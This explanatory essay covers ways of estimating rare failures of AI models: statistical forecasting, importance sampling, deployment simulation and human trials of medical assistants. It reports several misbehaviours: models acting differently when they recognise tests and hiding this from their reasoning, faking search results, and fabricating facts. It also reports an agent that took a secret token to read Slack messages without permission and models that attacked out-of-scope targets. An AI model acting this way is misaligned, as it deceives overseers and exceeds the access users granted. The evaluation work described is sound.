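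A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than many ordinary prompts. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur imagines testers who would get a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Learning as much from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a harmful response, if "unsafe" means one harmful response in 1,000 and "acceptable" means half that. But someone has to know how good the testers are. The chain could find out by giving its testers a version of the assistant with a planted fault. If the testers do find a failure, they still won't know how often customers would run into it.

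### Forecasting from near misses

Clean answers can hide near misses. One question might have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous answer and another a one-in-a-thousand chance, but a single attempt at each will probably look equally safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

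1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces the behaviour in question.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from about −2.2 at one in 10,000 to 0.4 at 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. For the top score among 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000.
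4. Fit a straight line, log S = aQ + b, where Q is the score, and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many quantities, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

Among n queries, the riskiest should have an S of about 1/n. Setting log(1/n) = aQ + b and solving for the score gives

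Q = −(log n + b) / a

The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed. A follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), gives the correct formula.

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests 1,000 questions. The tenth riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a severe error, the riskiest has a chance of one in 10,000, and the scores in between lie on a line. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5, and the forecast is:

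| Number of questions | Chance of a severe error on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

With the sign of b reversed, the last figure would be 99.7%.

If the line also describes all the less risky questions that matter, the chances add up to about 1.3 severe errors in a million questions, mostly from questions that each have less than a 1% chance of causing one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. After 1,000 answers without a severe error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 severe errors in a million questions. The forecast is lower partly because it uses more information, but also because it assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

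Getting the extra information can take a lot of computation. Estimating a one-in-10,000 chance by asking the same question repeatedly takes tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would produce one fixed piece of text, which takes a single pass through the model. They also ran a smaller experiment with repeated answers.

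The method was tested on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. Each test used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. For misuse, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

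The misses could be very large, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. The researchers also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A high forecast therefore seems a good reason to investigate, but a low one doesn't guarantee that failures will be rare.

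The forecast also depends on test queries and real ones coming from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If one pharmacy question in 5,000 comes from a parent using a foreign medicine with an unfamiliar strength, a test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including none, but a million questions from customers will include about 200. If the test includes none, the line will describe only the other questions.

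Schwarzer and Niekum took real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Those experiments used small models, and a deployer that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

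### Importance sampling

A developer with full access to a model can measure small chances with far fewer answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each failure a weight:

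p̂ = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x_i) and Q(x_i) are the probabilities of answer x_i under the original and altered models.

Suppose the original assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered copy does so once in ten. If every dangerous answer has become 1,000 times more likely, each one from the copy counts as 0.001. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy will be dangerous, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the original's rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were dangerous.

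With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling. They also found that a single attempt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most probable answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

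The weights can make the estimate unreliable when the altered copy rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose an assistant can recommend an overdose either by confusing units or by getting the interval between doses wrong, but the altered copy almost always confuses units. Most samples would contain no interval errors, so the estimate would usually be too low, and you couldn't tell from those samples. Occasionally an interval error would appear with a very large weight and make the estimate far too high.

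In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by penalising the copy for moving too far from the original. They estimated probabilities as small as one in a billion. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion answers to estimate a probability that small to within roughly 10%. But they used two small models and mostly simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, because they needed reliable reference values to check the estimates against. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

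Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel from the original model instead of the altered copy. They pause at intervals to duplicate the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. If they split one unfinished answer into ten, each copy gets a tenth of its weight, so misjudging which answers are likely to fail makes the final estimate noisier but still correct on average.

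All three methods, as tested, need access to the model's weights or internal activity. The pharmacy chain would have to ask the developer to run them, and the developer would need the chain's instructions and leaflets to test the assistant customers will use.

### Models seen only from outside

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's prompts and responses. RareTrap breaks one small probability into several larger ones. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most extreme responses. It then generates variations of those prompts, accepts only those whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats the process until enough responses pass the target.

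One of their targets was a response of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. After three rounds of keeping the top 10%, about 23% of the responses reached it, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.00023

or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 calls to the model. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only about one such response, which is too few for a useful estimate.

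The method needs a measure of how close a response is to failure. For overdoses, the pharmacy chain could divide the dose a response recommends by the maximum in the leaflet and look for ratios of 1.2, then 1.5, then 2. A measure for missing warnings would be much harder to find, because a warning is either there or not.

The prompts are a bigger obstacle. Eshra and colleagues built theirs from random tokens with the help of a second language model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They say their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. To estimate the rate for its customers, the chain would need a program that generates realistic questions in realistic proportions.

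### Failures that nobody has defined

All these methods require someone to say what counts as a failure. The rule of three uses a count of failures, the forecast uses the probability of a specified behaviour, and the sampling methods use a rule for recognising a failure.

Suppose a customer with a sudden, terrible headache and a numb arm asks which painkiller is best. The assistant recommends paracetamol, gives the correct dose and includes every warning in the leaflet. But the customer may be having a stroke and should call an ambulance. If the chain's definition of a severe error covers only false statements and missing leaflet warnings, the pharmacists could mark this answer correct. It would then count among the 3,000 clean results, and the 0.1% bound would not apply to mistakes of this kind.

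Medical researchers face the same gap. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. A trial that measured only blood pressure, for example, could easily miss depression.

The chain can reduce the gap by also asking its pharmacists a broader question, such as whether an answer could hurt the customer in any way. This would probably catch the headache example, but it still depends on a pharmacist recognising the danger from one conversation. Some harms might show only across many conversations, for example if the assistant slightly discouraged people from seeing a doctor.

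The chain should also keep the full text of every test answer. If someone identifies a new kind of failure later, the pharmacists can regrade the 3,000 stored answers without running the test again. Samples from Liu and colleagues' method can also be reused, because they still give an unbiased estimate when the definition of failure changes. With importance sampling, the chain might need a new altered copy, because the old one may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

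## How to forecast a new model's behaviour before release

All the measurements so far apply to one particular model. Developers release new models every few months, and the pharmacy chain may have to decide whether to move its assistant to one that nobody has used yet. A new model can be better on average and still have faults that its predecessor lacked. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it first appeared with that model.

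### Why ordinary tests predict everyday use badly

Developers test new models extensively before release, but mostly with prompts they wrote or chose to be difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) explains why the results reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use.

Part of the problem is narrow coverage, since a set of tests can easily miss something as odd as calculator hacking.

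The prompts are also deliberately unrepresentative. One of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the test's prompts about hate, about 146 times the rate in its replies to ChatGPT users (0.039%). Hard prompts help find weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate on them can move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of hard prompts on which the model assisted with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

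The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, points out that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its surroundings for a toy environment.

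### How often models can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

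This shows that the tests are recognisable, but not that the model noticed while taking them. The team therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, the model explicitly remarked on being in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight in general, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 62% and 76% of the test samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

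Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be increasing. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time to run them.

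A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### Deployment simulation in five steps

Instead of making tests look more realistic, Williams and colleagues start from real conversations. They call the method deployment simulation:

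1. Sample past conversations. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and removes everything after it.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers the user's message in place of the old one.
3. Search for new misbehaviour. An automated audit goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
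4. Estimate rates. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and counts. If 20 of 100,000 replies have a fault, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. Compare with reality. After release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model.

Because the users' messages are real, the simulation contains few signs that it is a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

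The method simulates only one reply in each conversation. The earlier replies came from the old model, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new one. If a new model tended to ask more questions before answering, for example, real conversations with it would soon look different from the old ones. The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

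### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The main test was the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models afterwards.

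Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded all the replies. The study therefore forecasts how often this grader will flag a reply, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 10, the measured rate will be about double the true one.

Simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Results from both simulation and hard prompts were available for nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%).

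The gap slightly overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for hard prompts concern extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and hard prompts in 7. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and hard prompts in 16.

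The forecasts of exact rates were typically fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. But many rates hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the median error was about 1.5-fold both for simulation and for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

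| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the fault to almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

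For their formal comparison, they scored each forecast with a logarithmic loss,

L = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the actual one. Lower is better. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that from assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time. There was therefore no evidence of an overall gain.

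This isn't good evidence that simulation adds nothing, either, because a few common faults largely determine the average. Simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it worsened its average more than the forecast for calculator hacking did, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind if tool results, which it forecast well, were left out.

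Simulation was more useful when the rate changed more. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. That is partly inevitable, since the old rate is already close when little changes. But a developer probably cares more about the larger changes, which the old rate can never predict.

The team registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After looking, it corrected two mistakes that had favoured simulation. Simulation's advantage over hard prompts had a p-value of 0.13 for the first set, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. Simulation did not do significantly better than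 assuming no change at any stage.

### Whether the audit finds new faults

Williams and colleagues report that their audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, a post-release audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no kind of misbehaviour that the list had missed.

The team calculated how common a new fault could be without being detected in the audit. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The team had allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault, so the total chance of missing one this common is at most 5%. This assumes that the audit always detects a fault that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for that assumption, since calculator hacking was fairly common and the team already knew about it.

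OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so the methods for rare failures are still needed.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service, for example if a search tool returns different results. It can also fail because users ask different things after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4, as well as on the older ones from GPT-5.2. The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

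forecast / actual rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / actual rate)

The first ratio shows the effect of changed traffic, because both sides use the same model and replay software. The second shows the effect of an imperfect replay, because both sides use the same model and traffic.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay on new traffic gives 20, and the replay on old traffic gives 40. The forecast from old traffic matches the actual rate only because replaying halves the rate and using older conversations doubles it.

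The imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software but can't control what users will ask. However, all these models were fairly similar chatbots. Changed traffic could have a much larger effect when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will use it differently.

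Traffic also changes while a model is in use. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's instructions for the model may explain some of this. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

The full comparison is possible only after release, when conversations with the new model exist. Before release, a developer can run the old model on that model's past conversations and compare the results with the rates already measured. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports such a check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mainly for rare faults, where chance has the most effect.

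OpenAI then compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the replay halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the overall risk, and released the model. The changes might be partly noise, because the statistical test would flag up to one in ten of the categories that had not really changed.

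The same report could not fairly check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had since changed its simulation too much. This is a weakness, because being able to check whether a forecast was right is one of the method's main advantages over ordinary tests.

### Agents and their surroundings

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and many of those files will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Several laboratories, including Anthropic in September 2026, have disclosed that models entered real systems during tests.

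Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult what the tools returned in the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of some network services. For instance, if the new agent ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, even if that was an error because a service had been down.

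A third model judged the simulation's realism by trying to pick out the real run when shown a real and a simulated one side by side. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated run half the time. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had them all. The agent might still notice something the judge missed.

OpenAI later used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor looked for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

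The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent. But Astra did worse than Sol on one type of behaviour, searching for credentials.

The simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the difference from the original traffic may come from Astra itself rather than flaws in the simulation, because several models produced that traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though Astra may sometimes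 have been aware of a test without putting it into words.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar difficulty when it tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the flaws that gave this away. AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake. If so, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real systems.

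### What outsiders can do

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside researchers need a substitute, such as WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing these conversations. Williams and colleagues ran three GPT-5 models on 100,000 of them. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of some fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

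Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but only good enough for a rough estimate. The predictions were much worse for faults connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

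Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average forecasting error for dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

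Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misalignment, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because everyday chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

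Anthropic also resamples past use. It lists a test for destructive actions "based on resampling" in one of its system cards. But OpenAI's own staff produced all the accuracy figures above from private data that outsiders can't check, so it would be unwise to assume that another developer's simulation is equally accurate.

### Replaying the pharmacy's own questions

A developer's forecasts would be of limited use to the pharmacy chain. The OpenAI study left out business accounts and companies that rent OpenAI's models, and none of its 20 categories covers wrong doses. The chain also has no conversations with an assistant to replay before its first launch.

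Once the assistant has been in use for a while, though, the chain can run its own simulation whenever it considers a new model. It could take 2,000 recent conversations, have both the old and the new model write the next reply in each, and ask pharmacists to grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Running both models through the same software would reduce the effect of any flaw in the replay, as it did for OpenAI.

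From the start, the chain would have to save what the assistant's tools returned. If a customer asked in June whether a sun cream was in stock, a replay in September with September's stock levels could mark a correct answer wrong. The chain would also need customers' permission to reuse conversations about their health. If people with embarrassing or serious conditions refuse more often, the replay will contain too few of their questions, and the chain may underestimate errors on those topics.

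## Why a known error rate does not reveal the consequences

Even if the pharmacy chain knew its assistant's error rate exactly, it would know only how many wrong answers to expect, not how many customers they would harm. That depends on what people and other systems do with the answers. The number of customers who end up doing the wrong thing is

W = N × [e × a + (1 − e) × m]

where N is the number of questions, e is the error rate, a is the share of wrong answers that customers follow, and m is the share of right answers that they misunderstand or disregard. Suppose a is 60% and m is 2%. With a million questions and an error rate of 4%, 43,200 customers do the wrong thing, and 19,200 of them had received a right answer. Halving the error rate would reduce the total by only 27%, to 31,600.

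The chain also needs to know what customers would do without the assistant. If 6% of them would have made a mistake by guessing or searching the web, the assistant prevents 16,800 mistakes a year despite giving 40,000 wrong answers. Testing the model alone can provide only one of these numbers, e.

### When the public uses the answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, chose one of five actions from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used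 whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions no better than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

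According to the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Even when a relevant condition did come up, about half of the participants' final answers didn't include one. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were not much better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

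The scoring probably exaggerates the gap for conditions. A list counted as correct if it had at least one match, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for actions, where everyone could choose only one.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

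The trial used models from 2024, and its participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o was much more helpful at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they can overrule it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, covered 39,849 visits.

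A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7–24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (95% interval 7–18%).

The results were probably better than in Oxford for several reasons. Clinicians know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggestion makes sense. The tool read the notes automatically, so nobody had to decide what to ask. It also commented on a decision that a clinician was already making, while the Oxford participants had to reach a decision from a conversation. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most.

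Penda's experience suggests that how an organisation introduces a tool matters a lot. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red signal, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the signals. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red signals fell to 20%, although the underlying model was still GPT-4o.

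### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

Fewer clinical errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from only about 40% of patients.

The results also imply that the doctors rating the visits found treatment errors in about 57% of those without the tool, since a 13% reduction meant one fewer error per 14 visits. Yet more than 95% of the patients who answered felt better a week later. Many minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, and some of the errors were omissions such as missing advice. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error.

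Even a measure based on patients' behaviour, such as how many seek care elsewhere, can mislead by rewarding inappropriate prescriptions. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

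Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 Penda clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure could mean, for example, that the patient returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

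The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily miss a smaller benefit. According to the researchers' simulations, detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Most of the good advice therefore had less effect than it could have, and some of the bad advice may have had no effect.

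Tests on simulated cases can measure whether a model's diagnosis is right, but not whether patients would have recovered more often, because there are no patients to follow up.

### When checkers share their mistakes

The pharmacy chain might have every answer checked by three other models, each of which makes the wrong judgement 4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.04³ of cases, or 0.0064%, which is 64 in a million answers. If the models are identical, all three are wrong together in 4% of cases, which is 40,000 in a million.

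Even a small overlap in the models' mistakes removes most of the benefit of using three. Suppose 1% of answers mislead all three models, and each makes its other mistakes independently. Each model is still wrong 4% of the time, but all three are wrong together in about 1% of cases, or 10,000 times a year. We can't tell from each model's error rate alone whether their mistakes overlap in this way.

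*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even ones from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it can't be put directly into the calculation above. But it means that agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it seems. To find out how often its candidate checkers fail together, the chain would have to run them on the same graded answers and count the joint failures.

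Shared errors also matter when separate organisations rely on the same model. If a customer doubts the assistant's advice and asks another pharmacy's assistant, a different model might correct the mistake, but the same model will probably repeat it. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for widespread reliance on one algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make organisations' decisions worse overall, even when it is the most accurate one available to each of them. For example, two firms might hire from the same list of applicants. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm has to take the next name from a list with the same mistakes. If it made its own, somewhat less accurate ranking, it might notice a good applicant whom the algorithm had ranked too low. Each firm may still prefer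 the algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own ranking.

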